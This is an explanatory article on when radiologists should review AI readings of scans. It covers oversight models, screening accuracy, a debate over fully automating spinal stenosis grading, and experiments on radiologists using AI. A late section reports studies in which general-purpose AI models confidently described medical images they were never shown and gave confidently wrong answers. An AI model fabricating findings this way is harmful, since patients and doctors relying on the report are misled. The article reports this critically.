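# Human oversight of AI in radiology: when to keep the radiologist in the loop

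## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop when AI reads scans?

Radiology is the branch of medicine that makes and interprets images of the inside of the body, including X-rays, mammograms (X-rays of the breast), CT scans (cross-sections built from many X-ray views) and MRI scans (made using magnetic fields). Radiologists are doctors who specialise in reading these images. Over the past decade, software trained on large collections of scans has taken on parts of this work. By the end of 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 1,000 AI devices for radiology, roughly three-quarters of all its AI clearances, according to *In the Loop, On the Loop, Off the Loop* (Hughes, 2026). Part of the software's appeal is that radiologists are in short supply. The UK has 30% fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a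 report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026).

The usual safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person, normally a radiologist, reviews each AI result before it takes effect. In a hospital, a scan passes through a series of decisions and the radiologist makes only some of them, although the phrase suggests one loop with one human.

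### One X-ray, from request to treatment

A lifelong smoker in England sees a family doctor about a cough and weight loss. The doctor asks for a chest X-ray, which makes the doctor the referrer under British radiation law. Under *The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, a practitioner, who must be a registered health professional, is responsible for deciding whether the examination justifies the radiation. An operator, typically a radiographer, positions the patient and takes the X-ray. One person can hold more than one of these roles, as some dentists do.

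The image then joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. The reader must record what it shows and what that implies for the patient. In Britain, software may support this step but may not carry it out alone, according to the government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*. The reader is usually a radiologist, but in emergency departments and minor injuries units, a referrer who is not a doctor may act on the image before the formal report is written. The British Institute of Radiology's *Advice sheet 3 non medical referrers to imaging* calls for training and written authority for this practice.

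The report goes back to the family doctor, who decides what happens next. Even if it reads "normal", the patient may still need a CT scan, as Nash and colleagues show with a nearly identical patient, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. The doctor who met the patient is well placed to see this, unlike software that has only the image. The patient may also speak up, since patients now see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does, according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

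If a hospital lets software report the normal X-rays, people still decide whether to take the X-ray, whether to believe the report and how to treat the patient, but no one trained to read X-rays looks at the image itself. A family doctor can order a CT because the patient's history is worrying, but is unlikely to spot a small nodule that the software missed. Under the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the treating clinician could ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI had reported.

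Breast screening works differently because most of the women who attend have no symptoms. European programmes rely instead on double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. When they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides, as the British screening programme's *Arbitration guidance* describes. Women who are recalled have triple assessment, which the *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* describes as more imaging, a clinical examination and, if needed, a needle biopsy. The other women wait until the next screening round, which in Britain is three years later.

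The assessment clinic will normally discover the mistake if the readers recall a healthy woman, but if they clear a woman who has cancer, nobody looks again until she has symptoms or her next screening invitation arrives.

### Counting right and wrong readings

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have breast cancer. The reading has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it detects the cancer in 80% of the women who have it, and a specificity of 97%, meaning it correctly clears 97% of the women without it.

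| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 56 | 298 | 354 |
| Cleared | 14 | 9,632 | 9,646 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

The recall rate, the share of screened women called back for more tests, is 3.5%. About one in six of those recalled has cancer. The reading misses cancer in fourteen women. Some of them will find a lump or develop other symptoms before their next appointment. Doctors record these cases as interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next is due. Others will reach the next screening undiagnosed. The number of interval cancers is therefore an imperfect measure of misses, especially since some of these tumours were not visible at the earlier screening.

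Double reading raises cancer detection by about 10%, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*. At that rate, a single reader would have found about 51 of the 70 cancers, and the second reader about five more. In a larger study reported by Diagnostic Imaging, the second reader alone found 627 of 7,055 cancers, or 9%. These tended to be smaller and of lower grade, and more of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Arbitration held the recall rate to 4.08%.

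Because cancer is rare among screened women, a high share of correct all-clears is weak evidence that a programme detects cancer well. In the example, 99.85% of the cleared women are free of cancer. But a programme that cleared all 10,000 women without looking at any mammograms would be right 99.3% of the time and miss every cancer, giving it a sensitivity of zero. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, likewise cautions that the share of correct all-clears depends on how common the disease is, and that a high share can occur alongside poor sensitivity for subtle abnormalities.

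AI software typically gives each scan a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, or operating point, above which it treats a scan as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. Nash and colleagues cite chest X-ray studies in which thresholds set for autonomous use gave sensitivity above 99% but specificity of only 28% to 67%. At those settings, 33 to 72 of every 100 normal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

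### Six roles for AI

Radiologists use AI for very different jobs, which differ in how much of the reading the software takes over.

| Role | What the software does | Who reads the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Marking regions | Points to places worth a look, without judging them | A radiologist reads every scan |
| Rating suspicion | Marks a finding and scores how worrying it is | A radiologist reads every scan |
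| Ordering the worklist | Moves scans that look urgent up the queue | A radiologist reads every scan, in a new order |
| Acting as second reader | Stands in for one of two readers, or checks after them | At least one radiologist reads every scan |
| Clearing normal scans | Reports the scans it scores as clearly normal | A radiologist reads only the rest |
| Reporting every scan | Issues every report | Nobody |

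Tools that mark suspicious areas on mammograms date from the early 2000s and persistently raised false alarms, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes breast-screening AI. Most of today's products also rate what they mark. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to track down each mark and decide whether it is real. The effect on reading time depends on the scan. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, a review by Kocak and Cuocolo (2026), describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. All of the saving came from X-rays on which the software had found nothing.

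Some newer systems draft reports as well as marking images. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that its First Read software, which drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, had received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Kocak and Cuocolo class draft text with marks and scores, as support for a radiologist who still interprets the image, even though drafting a whole report sounds like a large step towards independence. If the radiologist signs drafts without looking at the image, that classification no longer holds, and the software belongs several rows further down the table.

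When AI orders the worklist, a person still reads every scan, and only the timing changes. In one simulation that Kocak and Cuocolo cite, the average delay for critical findings on chest X-rays fell from 11.2 days to 2.7. The gain was smaller in a working hospital, where reports on CT scans showing a blood clot in the lung came back in 47.6 minutes on average instead of 59.9. Moving some patients forward delays others, and in another simulation the longest waits could grow unless the hospital guarded against it. Kocak and Cuocolo rate ordering the worklist as more autonomous than second reading, perhaps because the software acts before anyone has seen the scan.

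AI can serve as a "second reader" in two ways, one that reduces radiologists' workload and one that adds to it. In the first, the AI's reading replaces the second radiologist's only if it agrees with the first radiologist's. Otherwise, a second radiologist reads the mammogram as usual. A simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms suggested that this could remove up to 87% of second human readings. In the second, two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an arbitrator reviews those that both cleared but the AI flagged. This extra review adds work, and in routine screening it found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

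The biggest change in the table comes at clearing normal scans. Before that point, a radiologist sees every image, however quickly. From there on, the AI is autonomous, meaning it issues a result in place of a radiologist. The usual form is autonomous triage, in which the AI reports the scans it judges clearly normal and sends all others to radiologists. This is appealing because around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, by Vara's estimate. Kocak and Cuocolo list software that reports every scan as a concept that is not yet clinically viable.

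### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, someone reviews each AI result before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, nobody reviews each result, but someone supervises the system as a whole and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody reviews each result or supervises the system.

People in the field use these terms more loosely. Hughes places ChestLink, a system that clears normal chest X-rays, "off the loop", although quality checks continue in the background. Vara describes a similar arrangement for mammograms as keeping a human on the loop. AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* covered a debate in which the radiologist Saurabh Jha argued that radiologists should stay in the loop, but not necessarily for every X-ray. By the definitions above, that puts them on the loop. In *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines,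 and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) distinguish five positions, adding "in a parallel loop" and "over the loop", and favour keeping the human on the loop as a practical compromise for high-stakes imaging.

A person on the loop does a different job from a radiologist reading scans. Venugopal and colleagues illustrate this with a chart of AI results from one scanner. After a software update in week 6, the pattern of results jumped, crossing an alarm threshold in week 7. Staff paused the AI while they fixed the way it prepared the images, and by week 10 the results looked normal again. Somebody reading those scans one at a time could easily have missed the shift. But pausing the system in week 8 doesn't help a patient it wrongly cleared in week 7 unless someone rereads the earlier scans.

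Hospitals can use both kinds of check. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that effective oversight often needs several layers. In their example, AI flags possible bleeding on CT scans of the head. Radiologists or emergency doctors review the flags, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for drift, a change in the system's accuracy caused by changes in scanners, patients or practice.

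They also distinguish three things people may expect of an overseer. The least demanding is to take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A harder task is to notice that a result is wrong when there has been no sign of a failure. The hardest is to overrule the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, consistently enough that the two together do better than either alone. A radiologist might manage the first and fail at the last, so "a radiologist checks it" doesn't explain what the check achieves.

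### Two meanings of adaptability

Arguments for keeping the radiologist often appeal to adaptability, which has two unrelated senses here. One is a person's ability to cope with the unexpected. After an operation, for instance, one chest X-ray can look alarming but show just what the surgeon expected, while another that looks much the same calls for urgent treatment. In a report by Keen, *Automation, not replacement*, the radiologist Tara Retson warns that "AI fails in ways that we don’t expect." People are in the loop partly to deal with what nobody planned for.

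The other sense concerns software that changes after approval. A locked system stays the same until its maker releases a new version, while an adaptive one keeps changing in use. Adaptive systems are harder to regulate because the product a hospital is using a year later is not quite the one regulators examined. In the US, makers can describe expected updates in advance in a "predetermined change control plan". The EU's device rules were not originally written with adaptive algorithms in mind, according to *Post market surveillance for AI in medical imaging*. Software that is adaptive in this sense can still lack a human's flexibility. It may adjust its scores after thousands of new mammograms, yet still score a scan as normal when it is filed under the wrong patient's name. A locked system's accuracy can also change, because the scanners and patients around it change.

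### Practice in late 2026

Most radiology AI still assists a radiologist who reviews every result. A few products hold European certificates to clear normal scans without a radiologist, including ChestLink for chest X-rays and, since September 2026, Vara's system for mammograms. MedTech Dive reports that Vara's certificate still requires at least one radiologist to read every mammogram the system does not classify as normal. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt the feature straight away. In the US, radiologist Nancy Pham could point to only one autonomous diagnostic AI with FDA clearance in late 2025. It was LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic eye disease and is not a radiology product.

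## What is the argument for taking the radiologist out?

*When can we Kick (Some) Humans “Out of the Loop”?* (*Asian Bioethics Review*, 2024) argues that hospitals may sometimes drop the human check on AI, and that doing so can even be desirable. Many people who write about AI in medicine treat that check as a basic ethical requirement. Kathryn Muyskens, Yonghui Ma, Jerry Menikoff and Julian Savulescu wrote the paper with James Hallinan, a radiologist who helped to build the software it uses as its example.

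They deliberately chose an undramatic example. They think uses of AI in medicine differ so much that general warnings about opacity or bias often don't fit a particular case, so they start with one product and ask which of the usual worries apply to it.

### Grading a narrowed spine

Lumbar spinal stenosis is a narrowing of the spaces that nerves pass through in the lower back. It causes back and leg pain, mostly in older people. On an MRI scan, a radiologist grades the narrowing in the central canal, the lateral recesses at its sides, and the neural foramina, the openings through which nerves leave the spine. The grades help doctors choose a treatment. Grading is repetitive, and radiologists don't all use the same system.

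A team at Singapore's National University Hospital and the university's medical school developed Spine AI, which does this grading in two stages. One neural network finds the places to grade. A second, trained on scans that four radiologists had labelled, labels each place as normal, mild, moderate or severe. The software draws its results as boxes on the images. The radiologist corrects any that look wrong, and the software then writes a report.

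Hallinan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Model for Automated Detection and Classification of Central Canal*, compared the software and two specialist radiologists with a third radiologist, who had 31 years of experience and whose grades counted as correct. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

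If two readers agree on 90% of scans and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. These were the results on 50 patients, for telling normal or mild narrowing from moderate or severe:

| Place | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 | Spine AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central canal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Lateral recesses | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
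| Neural foramina | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On another 100 scans from an external test set, the software scored 0.95 to 0.96, which is close to specialist level, though slightly below it at the foramina. The software also failed to locate about 15% of the foramina. One specialist did no better, but the other located 97%.

Hallinan and colleagues also excluded patients with scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine) or metal implants, as well as poor-quality scans. A hospital that had dropped the radiologist would need some way to keep such scans away from the software.

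### How much time would removal save?

Muyskens and colleagues estimate that a report takes 10 minutes without the software and 3 minutes with it. Singapore's hospitals perform about 67,000 MRI scans of the lower spine each year, so saving 7 minutes on each would free roughly 7,800 hours. At S$100 an hour for a radiologist, that time is worth about S$780,000 a year.

Their source for the times is an experiment by Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Improved Productivity Using Deep Learning-assisted Reporting for Lumbar Spine MRI*. Eight radiologists read the scans of 25 patients with and without the software, a month apart. Average reading times ranged from 124 to 274 seconds without the software and from 47 to 71 seconds with it. The proportion saved, around 70%, matches the estimate, but the number of minutes does not, since even the slowest average without the software was under five minutes.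 If those times are right, the average saving was less than four minutes a scan, and the yearly total for Singapore would be at most about S$420,000. The ten minutes may include parts of the report that Lim and colleagues did not time.

The saving also depends on who reads the scan. In a test at another Singapore hospital, AI cut novice radiologists' reading time from about 23 minutes to 9, according to Radiology Business' *Artificial intelligence significantly reduces lumbar spine MRI interpretation times*.

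But all of these savings came with a radiologist still in the loop. Taking the radiologist out would save only the remaining time, which Muyskens and colleagues estimate at 3 minutes a scan, or 3,350 hours and S$335,000 a year. That is less than a third of the total benefit.

Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge that what they propose differs from what researchers tested. Their argument is about a later version that would issue its grades on its own. In 2021, Hallinan's own team did not expect radiologists or other doctors to accept full automation.

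### The conditions for removal

Under their proposal, a hospital may take the radiologist out when three conditions hold:

1. The AI does the task at least as well as a human expert.
2. An error would pose little risk to patients.
3. Faster, cheaper or more accurate reading would bring a large gain in wellbeing.

The article's abstract adds a fourth, that the task is not "essentially or importantly human", though in the body this is more of a supporting remark. Measuring spinal canals is mundane, so radiologists lose little by giving it up and gain time for other work. Muyskens and colleagues contrast it with art and writing, where automation could take away something people value doing.

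They also want to automate only part of a patient's care, which they divide into seven steps: the first visit, the scan, marking out the anatomy, grading the narrowing, diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. The radiologist's part runs from the scan to the diagnosis, and the software would work without a radiologist's supervision only in those steps. A doctor would still see the patient before and after.

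They think Spine AI meets the conditions. It grades stenosis about as well as specialists do, and stenosis is very common and not fatal. They see little risk of racial bias because the training scans came from Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian patients. They still want more research on how the software performs elsewhere.

Their claim that the 103 million people with stenosis are "equivalent to 11% of the world's population" is wrong. They are about 1.3% of the world's roughly 8 billion people. The 11% is an estimate for adults in the United States. The error barely weakens the argument, since 103 million patients are enough to make the gain in wellbeing large.

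### A machine or nobody

Where radiologists are scarce, patients can wait months for a result, and some scans are never read. Muyskens and colleagues argue that the choice in such places is often between a machine reading and no reading. When that is the choice, requiring a radiologist doesn't protect patients, because it leaves them without a diagnosis.

If the choice really is that stark, it supports a more radical conclusion than theirs, which is that the software need not match a specialist. Suppose 1,000 scans are sitting unread and 300 of them show serious narrowing. Software that found only 70% of those cases would fall well short of an expert, but it would still identify 210 patients whom nobody would otherwise have found. It would have to avoid doing too much harm through false alarms and false reassurance, but expert-level accuracy is a reasonable requirement only where there is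 an expert to replace.

It is unclear how often the choice is that stark. Spine AI is an awkward example because it is useful only where there is an MRI scanner and someone to treat the patient. Muyskens and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries may lack both. The argument works better for cheaper imaging, such as chest X-rays for tuberculosis.

Countries short of radiologists may also have a third option, teleradiology, in which a hospital sends its scans over a network to radiologists elsewhere. *It is Not Time to Kick Out Radiologists* (Nakamura, Sonoda and colleagues, 2024), a direct reply from radiologists and AI researchers in Japan, calls teleradiology "a far better choice" for these countries. This weakens the claim that a hospital must choose between a machine and nobody. But the remote radiologists need spare time, and somebody has to pay them. The paper gives no figures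 for either, and even Britain is short of radiologists. A hospital could also use both software and teleradiology, acting on the software's reading at once and getting a radiologist's reading later.

### What else is on the scan

The more damaging objection in the Japanese reply is that a radiologist does more than grade the spinal canal. Nakamura and colleagues point out that about 5% of lumbar spine MRIs show something clinically important outside the spine, such as a lung tumour at the edge of the image, a bulging abdominal aorta or a swollen kidney. The spine itself may contain cancer that has spread from elsewhere, or signs of multiple sclerosis. Spine AI that grades the canal would do nothing about these findings, whereas a radiologist looks for them without being asked, checks earlier scans and the patient's records, and telephones the referring doctor if something is urgent.

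At a rate of 5%, Singapore's 67,000 scans would include 3,350 patients a year with an important finding outside the spine. Full automation would save the same number of radiologist hours, based on the estimate by Muyskens and colleagues. Keeping the radiologist would therefore take about one hour of work, at a cost of S$100, for each of these patients. The real cost would be higher, since radiologists miss some of these findings, doctors already know about others, and three minutes may not be long enough to look properly. It would still be a small amount to spend for a chance to catch an early cancer.

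Spine AI is as good as an expert at grading the spine, but not at reading the whole scan. Nakamura and colleagues would let the software take over the measurements while a radiologist assesses everything else.

Their objection applies only to software with a single task, so it would not hold for a system that reliably looked for everything a radiologist looks for. In 2024 they thought such a system was far off, partly because GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, had done worse than random guessing on one set of medical images. Much more capable models have since replaced it, so that result is a poor guide to what software can do in late 2026. Nakamura and colleagues also argue that hospitals would need radiologists to keep testing any such system as scanners and patients change.

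### Can the surgeon catch the mistakes?

Muyskens and colleagues anticipate the objection that they aren't really removing the human, because a surgeon still looks at the scan before deciding whether to operate. They agree that people remain in other loops, but argue that removing one radiologist from one loop still matters because it challenges the assumption that nobody should ever do it.

They also rely on the surgeon for safety. If the software grades the narrowing as worse than it is, an unnecessary operation is still unlikely, because the surgeon can compare the grades with the images and the patient's symptoms, and surgery isn't always the preferred treatment.

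That is a decent safeguard against false alarms but a much weaker one against missed disease. A patient whose surgeon ordered the scan will probably return to the surgeon whatever the report shows. But if a family doctor ordered it and the report describes only mild narrowing, the patient may never be referred to a surgeon. Muyskens and colleagues assume that every patient sees a clinician after the scan, but a clinician who can't read an MRI can only notice that the report doesn't fit the symptoms. They discuss the harm of overdiagnosis at some length, but deal with missed cases mainly by noting that stenosis isn't life-threatening.

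Even a surgeon who sees the scan may not be well placed to check the AI's reading of it. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on their work, Davy van de Sande and two colleagues name four things a clinician needs for oversight to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its results, authority to challenge them and a practical way to intervene. A spinal surgeon has the authority and can ask for a second opinion, but may not have the time or know how the software tends to fail. Nakamura and colleagues consider responsibility for findings outside the spine too heavy for orthopaedic surgeons. They argue that whoever supervises diagnostic AI needs diagnostic skill close to the AI's own, which in their view points to a radiologist.

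Radiologists don't automatically pass this test either. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by HIFA (2026), a health information network, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure and automation bias often reduce human review of medical AI to a quick approval. Automation bias is the tendency to accept AI results that one should have rejected. If they are right, the fair comparison is between a busy surgeon and a busy radiologist, rather than ideal versions of them.

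### Does "low risk" rule out dangerous diseases?

The condition that errors pose little risk can mean that an error would do little harm if it happened. Software could then never clear scans for cancer or bleeding in the brain on its own, however accurate it was. The condition can also mean that expected harm, which depends on how often errors happen as well as how bad they are, is low compared with what would happen to the patients otherwise.

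Muyskens and colleagues mostly seem to mean severity, contrasting stenosis with heart failure. But they also cite with approval an automated system for detecting bleeding in the brain, which they believe has been on trial in Hong Kong "with no human in the loop and no parallel checks". They add that automation can be more urgent where the tradeoffs are steeper. That fits expected harm much better than severity.

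The Hong Kong study doesn't match their description. In *Artificial intelligence for detection of intracranial haemorrhage on head computed tomography scans*, Abrigo, Ko and colleagues (2023) ran their software on 1,372 head CT scans taken in one hospital's emergency department in July 2019. Radiologists or senior trainees had already reported every scan, and their reports served as the correct answers. The software wasn't used in any patient's care. Abrigo and colleagues call it "not an end-product" and imagine it helping emergency doctors when no radiologist is available. A different Hong Kong project came closer to clinical use. *Application of Artificial Intelligence to Medical Practice*, an abstract from the Hospital Authority's 2024 convention, describes a pilot of commercial software in emergency departments. The pilot followed a test on about 800 scans, in which the software's sensitivity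 and specificity were around 95% or higher.

The study's results still help define "low risk" because they allow a rough comparison of the options. Of the 1,372 patients, 84 had bleeding in the brain and 1,288 did not.

| Who reads the scans | Bleeds missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 1,288 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 84 | 0 |
| The 2023 software alone | 22 | 271 |
| The 2023 software, plus a person checking images it picks out | 6 at best | Not measured |
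| Software with the average accuracy of recent studies | About 5 | About 60 |

The software picked out five images from each scan for a person to look at. In 16 of the 22 scans it had wrongly cleared, at least one of those images showed the bleeding. But an emergency doctor at night would probably catch fewer of these bleeds, because Abrigo and colleagues already knew that the software had missed a bleed when they checked the images, and the bleeding was subtle in 11 of the 16 scans.

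The bottom row uses figures from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a review that pooled 51 studies and found an average sensitivity of 94.5% and specificity of 95.3%. Both may be lower on ordinary hospital scans. Abrigo and colleagues cite an earlier system that scored 0.993 on selected cases but 0.834 on scans collected over three months, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

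The case for letting software read scans alone depends on who would otherwise read them. In Hong Kong, where an emergency doctor looks at the scan first and a radiologist follows, handing the reading to the 2023 software would have been reckless. In a hospital with a CT scanner but nobody able to read its images, the same software would have found 62 bleeds that the staff would have missed. It would also have cleared 1,039 patients, of whom one in 47 was bleeding, so the staff would have had to treat each "normal" result as provisional.

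The condition therefore seems better read as being about expected harm. This reading also fits the argument about unread scans, which makes little sense if AI may not read scans for dangerous diseases, because patients are harmed most when those scans go unread. Severity still matters because any estimate of accuracy may be wrong, and patients are more likely to survive a mistaken estimate about stenosis than one about bleeding in the brain. That is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before automating the reading of scans for dangerous diseases, but not to forbid it.

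### Trust, responsibility and human contact

Some objections would remain even if the software made no more mistakes than a radiologist. Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it. A burglar can rely on a homeowner leaving for work at nine, and the prediction may be sound, but this isn't how a patient trusts a doctor of 15 years' standing. On the accounts Hatherley draws on, trust involves the other person's goodwill or an obligation they take on. Software has no goodwill and can't bear an obligation. If it misses a disease, people blame its makers, the hospital or the supervising doctor.

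Muyskens and colleagues present Hatherley's argument as a worry about trust in the institution of medicine, but Hatherley explicitly sets institutions aside and discusses trust between people. That makes the argument harder to apply to radiologists, since many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan and the relationship at stake is with the treating doctor.

Hatherley also allows that AI would do little harm to trust if it were just another tool, like a stethoscope, whose results a doctor interprets. Muyskens and colleagues place Spine AI in that category, and it marks the regions behind its grades, so a surgeon can look and disagree. But Hatherley expects AI to stop being just a tool as it improves. Once software is clearly more accurate than doctors, they ought to defer to it, and the patient then depends on the software, with the doctor relaying its results. A surgeon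 who can't tell whether a Spine AI grade is right is already partly in that position.

One of Mainz's (2023) objections in *Medical AI* is that at least one account of trust between agents doesn't exclude AI in the way Hatherley supposes. A patient whose scan would otherwise go unread may also reasonably care more about reliability than about trust.

Muyskens and colleagues reply that the treating surgeon remains responsible for the patient's care, with or without a radiologist. That works for the decision to operate, but it is less convincing when the scan shows a lung tumour that the surgeon was never trained to look for, whatever the law decides about liability. *From resistance to reliance* found that half of the 18 radiologists interviewed would take full responsibility for AI-related errors, while four would place it with developers, particularly where AI works without supervision.

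The worry about dehumanised care comes from Jotterand and Bosco (2020), in *Keeping the “Human in the Loop” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They would allow a technology into clinical medicine only if it serves human ends, respects personal identity and promotes human interaction. But they were writing about psychiatric devices that read and alter brain activity. In psychiatry, the patient's beliefs and sense of self are part of what the doctor treats, which is not the case when grading a spinal canal. Muyskens and colleagues answer that patients will hardly notice the absence of a radiologist they never see, and doubt that patients always value human contact above speed and accuracy.

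*Between Theoretical and Empirical Ethics of Healthcare Artificial Intelligence* (Jensen and Bjerring, 2026) includes evidence from a workshop at which patients feared that AI in radiology would mean less time face to face with doctors. Whether that happens depends on how hospitals use the hours they save. Muyskens and colleagues also predict, but have not shown, that public resistance will fade as people learn about the low risks and large benefits.

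Jensen and Bjerring themselves reject the rule that a clinician must always be able to overrule medical AI. Their example is breast screening in Denmark, where AI increasingly acts as the first of two readers. Its assessment counts as much as a radiologist's, and the human second reader can't overrule it alone. They suggest that the shortage of radiologists and the distress of waiting for a cancer result partly explain why people there find this acceptable. The Danish example goes less far than the Spine AI proposal because a human reader is still involved. Common practice can also be mistaken, but this example counts against requiring human override everywhere.

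They also mention a drawback that Muyskens and colleagues overlook. Junior doctors learn by doing routine readings, the repetitive work that looks safest to automate. If software takes over all of it, hospitals may later struggle to find people skilled enough to notice its mistakes.

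## Does a radiologist's check make AI's reading more accurate?

Keeping a radiologist in the loop improves accuracy only if the radiologist corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce new ones. That depends on how well the AI reads alone and on what radiologists do when its result differs from theirs. Experiments have measured both, and in them radiologists and AI together do worse than one might expect.

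### AI alone against radiologists in 2026

Software built for one task has to be judged separately from general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which accept images as well as text.

Single-task software often matches specialists, as Spine AI did at most of its grading. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hall (2026) reports in *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* that an AI for prostate MRI reached 0.89 in an international study. CheXpert, an academic algorithm for chest X-rays published in 2019, scored 0.85 in the main experiment described below, higher than 78% of the radiologists who took part.

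General-purpose models were much less accurate at first but have improved quickly. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, September 2025) introduced a test on which radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 57%, ahead of trainee radiologists, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

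The second version of the test, in 2026, gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. The strongest models nearly caught up with the panel on raw accuracy, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. But the main score also depends on confidence. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Developers have released newer models since, so the gap may already be smaller. Several of the tested models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often. If radiologists can't rely on a model's stated confidence, they can't use it to pick out the scans that need a second look.

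General-purpose models also do worse than specialised ones on some tasks. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 did much worse than Mammo-CLIP, a model for mammograms that classified 82.3% of cases correctly in one dataset. Writing a full report is harder still. *RadMatch* (2026) compared AI-written reports with a fixed template. On one large set of chest X-rays, only three models' reports had significantly fewer serious errors than the template, and one of those three averaged 2.08 errors a report against the template's 2.11. Most of the models for CT scans didn't beat the template.

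Benchmark scores for these models need particular care because the models often describe images they haven't been given. In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models about images without supplying them. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those commonly used in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When asked repeatedly about nonexistent medical images, Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed disease more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis.

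A model can outscore radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark without being able to read an X-ray. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without seeing any images. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On questions that weren't in its training data, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, by exploiting patterns in the wording.

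The finding doesn't carry over to software like CheXpert, which takes in only an image and so has no wording to exploit. But human review should easily catch one error it reveals. If an upload fails and the model reports on a scan it never received, a radiologist who opens the file will see at once that the scan is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that these descriptions look just like real ones, so a family doctor who gets only the report may not notice.

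### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, first circulated in 2023 and revised in August 2026) reports the most informative experiment on the radiologist's check. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and gave them chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford.

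Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. For each possible finding, the radiologist gave the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

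A radiologist who sees the same X-ray twice may remember it, but using different X-rays makes the comparison noisier. Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran three versions of their experiment. In the first, 159 radiologists never saw the same patient twice. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays without AI and then again with it. The results were similar in all three.

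Agarwal and colleagues judged who was right by averaging the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen both the X-ray and the patient's history. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. Many chest findings have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But their average accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

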